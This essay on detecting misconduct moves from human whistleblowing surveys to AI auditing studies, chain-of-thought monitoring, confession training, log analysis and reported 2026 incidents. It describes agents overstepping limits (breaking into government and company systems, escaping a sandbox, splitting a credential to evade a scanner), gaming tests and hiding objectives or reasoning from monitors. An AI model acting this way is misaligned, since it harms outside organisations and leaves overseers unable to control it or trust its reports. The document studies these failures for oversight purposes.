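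Staff surveys can reach many more people. The Global Business Ethics Survey, which the American non-profit Ethics & Compliance Initiative runs, asks employees whether they have observed misconduct, whether they reported it and whether they then experienced retaliation. The retaliation rate in such a survey covers only people who reported. Suppose 1,000 employees see misconduct, 600 report it and 240 of those suffer for it, a rate of 40%. The 400 who stayed silent may have had more vindictive managers. If 70% of them would have suffered, the risk for an average witness was

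(240 + 280) / 1,000 = 52%

An employer that publishes the 40% figure to encourage people to speak up could therefore understate the danger to those who are still silent. Surveys can also overstate it, because someone who misses a promotion after complaining may blame the complaint when the manager had other reasons.

Rewards seem to persuade some people to accept the risk of exposing fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where the government is a large customer, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues accounted for healthcare's heavier regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's firms. False accusations don't seem to explain the difference either, since a smaller share of lawsuits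 were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries.

The three rewards already settled were worth $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but they took five to ten years to arrive. Few employers could offer rewards this large. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, although their data end in 2004, which left little time for an effect to appear.

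### Why people who know say nothing

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed a small number of employees and found that most could recall a concern they had not raised with a superior. Their most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them, which could damage relationships they valued. This fear is much milder than the fear of losing one's job, and a law against retaliation would do little about it. Interviews like these are useful for identifying reasons for silence but not for estimating how common each one is. Interviewees may also have favoured some explanations over others, since caution is easier to admit than indifference.

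Some people who know about misconduct are afraid because they took part in it. Dyck and colleagues thought a wish to avoid legal liability helped prompt the disclosure in about 35% of the cases with a named employee. But the same worry can keep someone quiet if they would certainly be punished for confessing and probably wouldn't be if they stayed silent. Brereton dealt with this by protecting soldiers from having their own evidence used against them.

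Witnesses who stay silent because they think nothing will happen are easily mistaken for witnesses who are afraid. Anonymity won't help them, because they have no reason to report even if it is perfectly safe. Employees may have grounds for this belief when the culprit is senior. In the examiners' cases, 12% of owners and executives received no punishment from their organisation, compared with 2% of managers and 2% of ordinary employees. An overseer can weaken this belief by telling the witness what happened after the report, and by telling everyone else as much as privacy allows.

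A witness may also stay silent out of loyalty, without being frightened or resigned. The Australian soldiers who disliked what a patrol commander had done still depended on the men beside them. A reward for reporting might only make the betrayal feel worse. But someone who won't expose a colleague to punishment may be willing to say that a colleague needs help or that a practice is dangerous, so it can help to give people a way to raise a problem without starting with an accusation. Loyalty can also encourage internal reporting. At Wells Fargo, some regional leaders told their superiors that the sales targets were wrong long before the story reached a newspaper.

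When misconduct has become normal, a witness may not think there is anything to report. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College described officers who certified that their units had met requirements when they knew they had not. The army had imposed more compulsory training and paperwork than anyone had time to complete, and superiors still expected officers to sign for all of it. Officers came to treat the signature as a formality. Wong and Gerras relied on discussions with officers, so they could explain how the habit arose better than they could measure how common it was.

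More hotlines would not have helped much, because the people who received the false certificates had often signed similar ones themselves. Punishing a few officers would have been unfair and might have taught the others to word their certificates more carefully. Wong and Gerras argued that the army should impose fewer requirements so that officers could answer honestly.

Normalisation also affects survey results. If an officer no longer considers a false certificate dishonest, he can truthfully answer that he has seen no misconduct. It would be better to ask whether he had time to complete all the training he signed for.

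## Controlled tests of ways to detect misbehaviour in AI models

AI developers can test detection methods by deliberately inducing misbehaviour, whereas a bank can't hire a known embezzler to test its auditors. Developers train a copy of a model to have a particular fault, give it to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the investigators find it. Researchers call such a copy a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. Developers can also tell a model to misbehave, or give it a task that it can pass only by cheating.

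When researchers plant a fault themselves, they know which models or sessions contain it, so they can measure the detection rate directly. Fraud researchers had to estimate their detection rate using the collapse of an accounting firm. If the test also includes models without the fault, researchers can measure the false-alarm rate too.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Five models are too few to measure the audit's error rates precisely. An audit that caught only half of such saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in eight, and an audit that wrongly flagged half of all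 harmless models would clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, because the researchers had not trained them to conceal what they were doing.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test with a model that concealed its fault. During reinforcement learning, a program called a reward model often scores a model's answers. The researchers trained their model on documents about supposed biases in reward models, and it learned to exploit these biases for higher scores, even when this made its answers worse for users. They then trained it not to reveal this objective.

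Four teams looked for a fault in an AI model without knowing what the fault was. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model, much as a customer would. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first three teams found the fault and the fourth did not.

The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious passages. They also used a *sparse autoencoder*, software that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often name. Some of those components concerned the biases of reward models. A third technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to conceal its objective when answering as an assistant, so it could still reveal the objective when writing as the user.

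Only one team worked without the extra access, and it may have done worse because it was less skilful or less lucky than the others. The other three had both the training data and the model's internals, so the result does not show which they needed. Still, outside evaluators and regulators often have only the fourth team's level of access, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to audit a model by talking to it.

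*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which a single team tried to identify which of ten models were *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on tests of their ability. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation was again not enough to identify them. The study gives no detection rate, because ten models cannot represent every way of sandbagging and a team that has learned the answers can't play again. Several techniques looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, which makes the evidence easier to find.

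### Automated investigators

An AI investigator can start each game without any memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, describes an AI agent that investigated the model with the hidden objective. The agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early idea, so the researchers ran many agents at once and had another agent pool their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. At the single-agent rate, ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but the pooling agent also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

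A method that works on one planted fault may fail on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 faulty models by planting each of 14 faults in four ways. One model flatters every user, another invents references when asked for sources on AI safety, and a third favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers trained each fault into a model using either example conversations that showed it or documents that described it. At first the models readily admitted their faults when asked, which a competent deceiver would not do. The researchers then trained them not to admit the faults, either by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing or by using a method that also penalised answers that revealed the fault.

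The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It examined each faulty model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It was counted as successful if any guess was right, so a person acting on its findings would have to rule out up to nine wrong ones.

| What the investigator could do | Share of runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Converse with the model | 35.5% |
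| Also see answers altered to be more honest | 22.3% |
| Also have a helper supply many opening words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also have a helper prompt the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Also have a helper give the model many pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

How the researchers planted the faults mattered as much as which tools the investigator used. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found 51.3% of the faults planted through documents when the model had learned by imitation not to admit them. It found only 22.2% of those planted through example conversations when the researchers had penalised the model for admitting them.

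Some tools made particular faults much easier to detect. One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Conversation rarely exposed this, since the investigator had no reason to claim to work there. When the investigator used a tool to make the model write users' messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

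The tools that examined a model's internals did less well than clever prompting. They helped with the easiest models but slightly reduced success on models that the researchers had penalised for admissions. This seems to conflict with the human teams' results. However, those teams also had the training data, and skilled people may make better use of internal evidence than a small AI model does. Haiku sometimes misread the evidence it had. For example, one model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Haiku mistook this for ordinary flattery even though the summaries available to it described the change plainly.

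Every model in the benchmark has a planted fault, so the test measures how often faults are detected but not how often a sound model is wrongly flagged. The altered answers in the table did harm because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time. An overseer who used the same method on a sound model might conclude that it was dangerous.

### Invented scenarios

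In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for finding faults in AI models that nobody planted. A person writes a short description of a situation. An auditor model then acts out the situation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that 111 such descriptions drew a wide range of misbehaviour from 14 leading models, including deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

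Petri's results show what a model did in those situations, but not what share of the model's faults the tool found, because nobody knows the total. AuditBench provides a partial check. When the investigator could read Petri's results, it found the planted fault in 30.9% of runs, slightly fewer than with conversation alone. It did much better with models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs instead of 17) and worse with models that withhold information to protect animals (37 instead of 60). Many investigators seem to have relied on Petri's findings and stopped exploring. Petri's standard situations mostly concerned opportunities for serious sabotage, so an investigator that relied on the results would tend to overlook other faults.

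A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. The factories in Gujarat had the same advantage when they knew which day the auditor would come. An auditor model has to invent a workplace, with files, colleagues and error messages, and it can make mistakes that reveal the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 situations and introduced measures to make the tests more realistic.

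*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) builds its tests by continuing public records of ordinary coding sessions, so the model begins with a real history rather than one an auditor made up. The method can't remove every clue that the session is a test, because the auditor still has to write what comes next.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the amount of misbehaviour an audit draws out can also depend on the background material the auditor model receives. Two developers could therefore report different rates of misbehaviour for equally well-behaved models because they briefed their auditors differently.

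### Reading the chain of thought

Audits examine a model under test conditions, but an overseer also needs to know what it does while working. In March 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior*, an experiment with models that were learning to write code. Some cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The researchers gave one monitor only the models' actions and another both the actions and the chain of thought. The second monitor caught considerably more cheating, largely because the models often wrote down their plan to cheat before carrying it out.

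A developer might then penalise the model whenever the monitor finds such a plan. Suppose an agent gets one point for passing the tests and loses two if its reasoning mentions cheating. It can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. If the problem is too hard to solve honestly, only unmentioned cheating earns the point, so training will favour it even if the agent never decides to deceive anyone.

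OpenAI tried this and found that the penalty stopped some of the cheating. Much of it continued, but the models' reasoning no longer revealed the intention to cheat, so the monitor became less useful just when the overseer had most reason to think the problem was solved. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to train strongly against what appears in the chain of thought. Developers who follow this advice can still use the monitor to find where models cheat and fix the tests that reward cheating.

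The advice protects the chain of thought from one kind of damage, but monitoring can fail for other reasons. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring depends on any reasoning required for a harmful action appearing in a form the monitor can read. A model might instead reason illegibly or without writing anything down. Some harmful actions, such as deleting a file, may need hardly any reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a model may escape a monitor even when it can't do the task without its chain of thought.

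In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to measure *monitorability*, which they defined as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of what an AI agent does. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of their tests, in which the monitor reads the reasoning but not the final answer. The tests are of three types:

- Researchers add something that may influence the answer, and run the question with and without it to measure its effect. The monitor has to recognise the influence from the reasoning.
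- The monitor has to identify steps the model took, such as the theorems it applied to a mathematical problem.
- The monitor has to predict something about the answer, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task when it lacked necessary information.

A monitor can do well on one type of test and badly on another. A model usually has to write down the theorems it uses in a proof, but it can follow a hint without mentioning it. A high score on theorems is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can detect hidden influences.

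### A less readable model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the fuller technical document, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

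When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. These experiments measured what Astra can do under instruction, so they provide little evidence of how often it would try this unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

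Astra's greater control over its chain of thought is weaker evidence about its monitorability than the direct tests are. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control and monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship between them varied from test to test, so a model that can follow instructions about how to reason is not always harder to monitor.

OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, its newer model, Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. The flags would also fall by half if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor recognised only half as much of it. OpenAI's other tests found Astra better behaved too, so the improvement is probably at least partly real, but the number of flags can't show how large it is.

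The company now monitors all of Astra's work with tools, for outside customers as well as its own staff. This closes the kind of gap that left the cyber tests unmonitored before the attack on Hugging Face. Greater coverage can make up for some loss of detection, but this coverage is already complete, so if monitorability fell again, the company would detect less misconduct.

### Asking the model to confess

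An overseer can also ask the model what it did. In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models to write *confessions*. After answering, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions, including any shortcuts it took. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

If the model earns a point for its answer by cheating, it keeps that point whether or not it confesses, and it gets another for honesty if it does. A single score that deducted points for admitted cheating would teach it not to confess. Brereton's inquiry into the Australian special forces used similar reasoning when it promised soldiers that prosecutors would not use their evidence against them.

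Because the rewards are separate, confessions reveal cheating to the developer but do not reduce it. The judge must also be able to tell an honest confession from a false one. Researchers can make this possible in training by setting tasks with known traps, but a model that has learned to admit misbehaviour the judge can detect may not admit misbehaviour the judge would miss.

A model can fail to confess misconduct, or it can confess to misconduct that never happened. The rate of the first error depends heavily on whether it is measured across all sessions or only those with misconduct. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 sessions and confesses in 60 of those 100. It has failed to confess in 40 sessions, which is 4% of all sessions but 40% of those with misconduct. An overseer needs the second figure to estimate how much misconduct the confessions leave out.

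A model also can't confess to something it does not recognise as wrong. If an agent finds a file of answers in a project folder and takes it for ordinary reference material, it may honestly state that it followed every instruction. Better incentives would not help, because it isn't hiding anything. The American officers who signed false training certificates were in much the same position once they saw the signature as a formality. Asking the agent which files it opened and whether it changed any tests would probably help, since it can answer without judging its own conduct. Supervisors can then check its answers against the log.

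Confessions concern what a model did in a particular session. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a related technique that trains a model to report tendencies it acquired in earlier training. Anthropic found that the technique also worked on models that had acquired their tendencies in very different ways. Such a self-report could give investigators a place to start, although they would still need to test whether the tendency was real.

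### What a success score conceals

Developers commonly judge AI agents by the share of tasks they complete. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which agents' logs gave a different impression from their scores. Some agents had copied answers from web pages or altered the code that graded them, which made them look more capable than they were. Others had failed because a tool was broken. An agent that makes a typing error also gets the same score, zero, as one that deletes a whole branch of a software project.

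Kirgis and colleagues then examined a test of airline customer service, in which agents talk to simulated passengers and must follow the airline's policy. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions and expected answers that broke the policy. On average, the 13 models in the study succeeded on all five attempts at 20.8% of tasks. Without the faulty tasks, the average was 40.0%.

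Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that nearly every model failed. Removing such tasks would raise the average score even if nothing was wrong with them. Judging from the figures, the models had passed all five attempts on under 2% of the removed tasks. The correction is therefore valid only if those tasks really were faulty. Kirgis and colleagues checked each one by hand, and another group had independently reported many of the same problems.

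The logs also showed misconduct that was not visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated passenger pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the whole test, but in these tasks GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that better tests would help, but they doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut. They also respond to the objection that reading logs requires AI judges, which can be wrong. They argue that recognising one kind of behaviour in a transcript is easier than carrying out the whole task, and that people can check a sample of the judgements. This is convincing when the overseer knows which behaviour the judge should look for, but it leaves open what to do about misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

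### Finding faults that nobody has listed

AI judges can miss a new way of cheating even when they are shown it. On one coding test, agents used a standard command to look through a project's history, found the solution there and copied it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step." The model recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

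Hodoscope, the tool they built, does not need a list of offences. It looks for behaviour that is common in one group of logs and rare in others, such as the logs of different models doing the same test. It works in five steps:

1. The software splits each log into single actions, such as one command or one edit.
2. An AI model summarises what each action was and what it was probably for, leaving out names that are specific to the project.
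3. The software places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together.
4. For every point on the map, it calculates how densely one group's actions are packed there, minus the average for the other groups.
5. A person examines actions from the areas where the difference is largest and decides whether anything is wrong.

Jacob and Levitt also used comparisons, in their case between classrooms, to look for cheating teachers, but they had to decide beforehand what cheating would look like in the test answers. With Hodoscope, the person who reads the highlighted actions decides what counts as misbehaviour.

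Zhong and colleagues tried it on three coding tests with more than 63,000 actions in total. They measured how many actions a reviewer would have to examine before finding the first clear case of cheating.

| Test | How agents cheated | Actions examined with Hodoscope | Actions examined in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Copied the original code from the project's history | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | Changed the tests or wrote code to fool them | 4 | 91 |
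| SWE-bench | Copied later fixes from the project's history | 3 | 29 |

The problem with Commit0 was new. In this test, an agent has to rewrite code that has been removed from a project, but the designers had left the original code in the project's history. The researchers told the designers, who removed it from the history. The score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, then fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four others lost about 12.5 percentage points each.

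The numbers in the table make the tool look somewhat better than it is, because they cover only actions from the group that the researchers knew had cheated. A reviewer who did not know which of several models was cheating would have to look at each one. That would still be far less work than reading whole transcripts. The researchers needed less than ten minutes for each discovery.

Hodoscope works poorly when every group misbehaves equally often, because it then has no difference to highlight. An overseer whose agents are all copies of one model would need to compare them across different kinds of task, or with an older model. A single harmful act may also be too rare to stand out on the map. Many differences are innocent, since models have different habits, so a person has to judge each one.

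The tool compares actions, so it does not depend on the agent's account of its intentions. Zhong and colleagues consider this important because OpenAI found that penalties can lead models to leave their intentions out of the chain of thought.

Once people find a new kind of cheating, they can describe it to an ordinary monitor. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to their monitors' instructions. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1, an older model, but fell from 86% to 58% for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. The examples may have led the stronger model to focus on those forms of cheating and miss others. An overseer should therefore retest a monitor after giving it more guidance, even when the guidance is accurate.

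### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

The agents that copied code in Commit0 were not specially trained to cheat. But most detection rates were measured on faults that researchers planted, usually by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. A natural fault may develop gradually over much longer and more varied training, which may make it easier or harder to find.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behaviour in a model affects its detection. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about military matters. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Then they tried to detect it with four techniques that examine a model's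 internal activity.

The results varied greatly with how the quirk was planted, even though the models behaved much alike. One of the seven methods added the quirk during a stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how a natural fault would arise. The quirk was often harder to detect in these models, and generally harder still in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Detection rates measured on models with quirks planted in the usual ways may therefore be too high.

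In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a fault in a model can damage the rest of it. Some published models with planted faults had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their chains of thought were easy to tell apart from those of the original model. One had learned to give only yes-or-no answers, so it gave no explanation when an investigator asked it to explain a decision. Across 19 models with planted quirks, one common technique for reading internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities. Testing a detection method on a damaged model may therefore make the method look worse than it is.

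An overseer can't correct for these errors by lowering every published detection rate, because she doesn't know which of them is larger. Both studies also used small models and mainly tested techniques that examine a model's internals, so they give less reason to doubt tests of monitors that read logs. But a fault that researchers plant by instructing the model may be less subtle than one that develops naturally.

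Tests such as ImpossibleBench measure cheating that researchers did not train into the agent. The tasks have no honest solution, so an agent that passes must have cheated, and researchers can count the cases. The situation is artificial, since few employers deliberately set impossible tasks, and an agent might cheat in a subtler way when honest work could have succeeded.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each detection method on models with faults planted in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models future ones will resemble. An overseer who needs a single figure for planning would be safer using the worst result than the average. At worst, the automated investigators in their study found about 22% of hidden faults, compared with 51% in the easiest models.

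## What has been observed in AI agents at work

Developers looking for misbehaviour in the logs of AI agents doing ordinary work don't know how much there is, because nobody planted it there. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed logs they had already stored and found that their agents had got into the computers of other organisations, some of which had not noticed either.

### How long discovery took

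On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a closed part of a website where Services Australia, a government agency, publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. While training and testing the agent's experimental model, OpenAI had asked it how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published figures. Instead it got past the public pages, ran commands, wrote files and took internal files, credentials and statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

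OpenAI noticed the unauthorised access on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 30 days, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that OpenAI had sent its message to a general inbox that officials check once a day. The choice of inbox was careless, but it can explain a day's delay at most. OpenAI had already known about the access for 30 days when it sent the message, and it admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

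Anthropic was also slow to notice its own cases, but told the victims much sooner. Its models were being tested on finding hidden information on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner in the tests. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 got into the systems of a real company with the same domain name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 systems downloaded it. A third model, used only for research, stopped once it recognised that it had reached a real system.

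The earliest of these acts dated from April. Anthropic halted the tests on 23 July and identified the incidents the next day, from evidence that had been in the logs all along. It began telling the victims on 27 July. According to Income Magazine's *Claude, modelul de inteligenţă artificială al Anthropic*, two of the three organisations had not known about the incidents, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it went public.

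Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the same attack led OpenAI to begin its own review. Hugging Face had discovered and announced the break-in itself, so both companies' searches trace back to one victim noticing that something was wrong.

| What the agents did | Date of act (2026) | Developer found out | Those affected learned | Public learned | How it came to light |
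|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: entered a closed part of the Medicare statistics site | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September | Search of old logs |
| Anthropic: got into three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Search of old logs |
| OpenAI: broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face found out for itself | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | The victim's investigation and an alert at OpenAI |
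| OpenAI: exchanged messages on a German wiki | By June | Unclear | Moderators were deleting pages in June | Early September | Outside researchers read the wiki's edit history |
| OpenAI: reached an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Same day | Unclear | By 25 September | Monitoring |

The table leaves out acts that nobody has discovered yet, so its delays are probably shorter than those for misconduct in general.

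Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Most believed they were still in the exercise, so a monitor that searched their reasoning for intent to do wrong might have found nothing. Checking whether the test network was sending traffic to the internet would probably have exposed the mistake in April. PyPI's security systems caught part of it and removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic did not discover what its model had done until the July review.

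People with no access to OpenAI's logs revealed the wiki case. DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. Fortune (2026) adds that the posts stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. The timing is circumstantial evidence of what employees knew, but OpenAI has since acknowledged not disclosing the episode publicly.

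### What the totals count

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the search for these cases covers about 50 petabytes of records and uses some 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI systems flag possible cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), gives the same totals.

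The number counts each organisation that received a notice once, whatever happened there, so it is a poor measure of harm. Some of these organisations may have suffered no break-in, because OpenAI also sends notices when it can't establish whether the information an agent took was meant to be public. The company's Australian cases show how much the incidents vary. At Services Australia, an agent got into a closed system. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and it is unclear how much of this the department meant to leave open. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past the access controls and failed, and the material they did download appears to have been public. OpenAI also listed a fourth agency, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales.

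At the end of July, CTech, citing Reuters, reported that the review had found a few more incidents, which one source described as limited in scope, and that none of the agents involved were believed to have left OpenAI's own network. Around the time it paused training in late September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations. It later said the number was above 100 and that it expects to notify more.

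The count of affected organisations can rise as a team searches more of the logs, even if the agents do nothing new. A rising count therefore does not show that the agents were behaving worse. Suppose that agents had affected 400 organisations by the end of July, and that the logs contain evidence about each one. A team that has searched a tenth of the logs will have found about 40 of the organisations, and a team that has searched half will have found about 200. The count would also rise if the team used a better filter or decided to notify organisations in more doubtful cases.

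For the same reason, a developer that reports no incidents may simply have searched less. A review like OpenAI's costs more than $15 million a month, which few companies could afford.

Calculating a rate of misconduct requires a denominator, the number of sessions in which the misconduct could have happened. Anthropic's disclosure seems to provide one, because the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. Three affected organisations in 141,006 runs is about one for every 47,000 runs. But several runs may have affected the same organisation, and a run without an internet connection could not have affected any. If only 3,000 of the runs had been connected, the rate would be one organisation for every 1,000 connected runs. The numerator is also uncertain, because Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that Anthropic has found a fourth case, which the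 July search had either missed or not covered.

Outsiders' discoveries could help show how complete a developer's review is. Fortune (2026) describes independent researchers who traced OpenAI's agents to more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Agents had made close to 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help each other with tasks. Checking how many of these sites OpenAI's review had also found would give a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of sites, though it could not cover activity that leaves no public trace.

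### A test with a known number of runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran AI agents through a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times and recorded every run. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, it counted 19 actions it had not authorised, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 19 actions took place in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate for this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. The number of affected runs is safer to use than the number of actions, because an agent that has misbehaved once tends to do so again, and a few runs can produce many actions. The totals of 17 and two show how the models compare only if each model had a similar number of runs.

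In the worst run, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve it. The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, and no real-world harm followed. The agents took no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs, so Stanciuc's conclusion that agents will improvise harmful tactics as soon as they have the means is too strong.

The scenario was about hacking, so it gave agents far more opportunity to misbehave than a request to summarise invoices would. Multiplying 8% by the millions of sessions people run each day would therefore greatly overestimate how often agents misbehave. The rate is more useful for comparisons, such as checking whether the next model does better in the same scenario.

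### Steps that look harmless

Many monitors judge one action at a time, blocking a forbidden command or asking the user to approve a sensitive one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes why this was not enough for a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring, and saw misbehaviour that its tests before deployment had not caught.

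One case involved the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told its model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The contest's instructions ask people to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Software was supposed to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the software, found one and posted its work. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method in a series of record-breaking entries. One of these came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which credited the OpenAI model.

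In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked it after detecting a credential in its output. The model then split the credential into pieces that the scanner did not recognise and reassembled them later. Each step could pass inspection on its own, but anyone who read the whole session would have understood what the model was doing, because it told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to get round the scanner.

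The advantage of reading whole sessions follows from the arithmetic of rare events. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is bad, and that a certain kind of step, such as trying another route after a refusal, is twice as common in bad sessions as in good ones. One such step raises the probability that the session is bad to about one in 5,000, which is not worth an alarm. If a session contains ten of them, and they are independent, the odds double ten times:

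(1 / 9,999) × 2^10 ≈ 0.10

Odds of 0.10 are a probability of about 9%, which would justify a few minutes of someone's time. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier steps will never reach those odds. But real steps are seldom independent. If a website is broken, ten refusals from it are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so treating them as independent would produce false alarms.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long sessions, which was part of the problem. Training them to retain instructions helped keep them within the rules.

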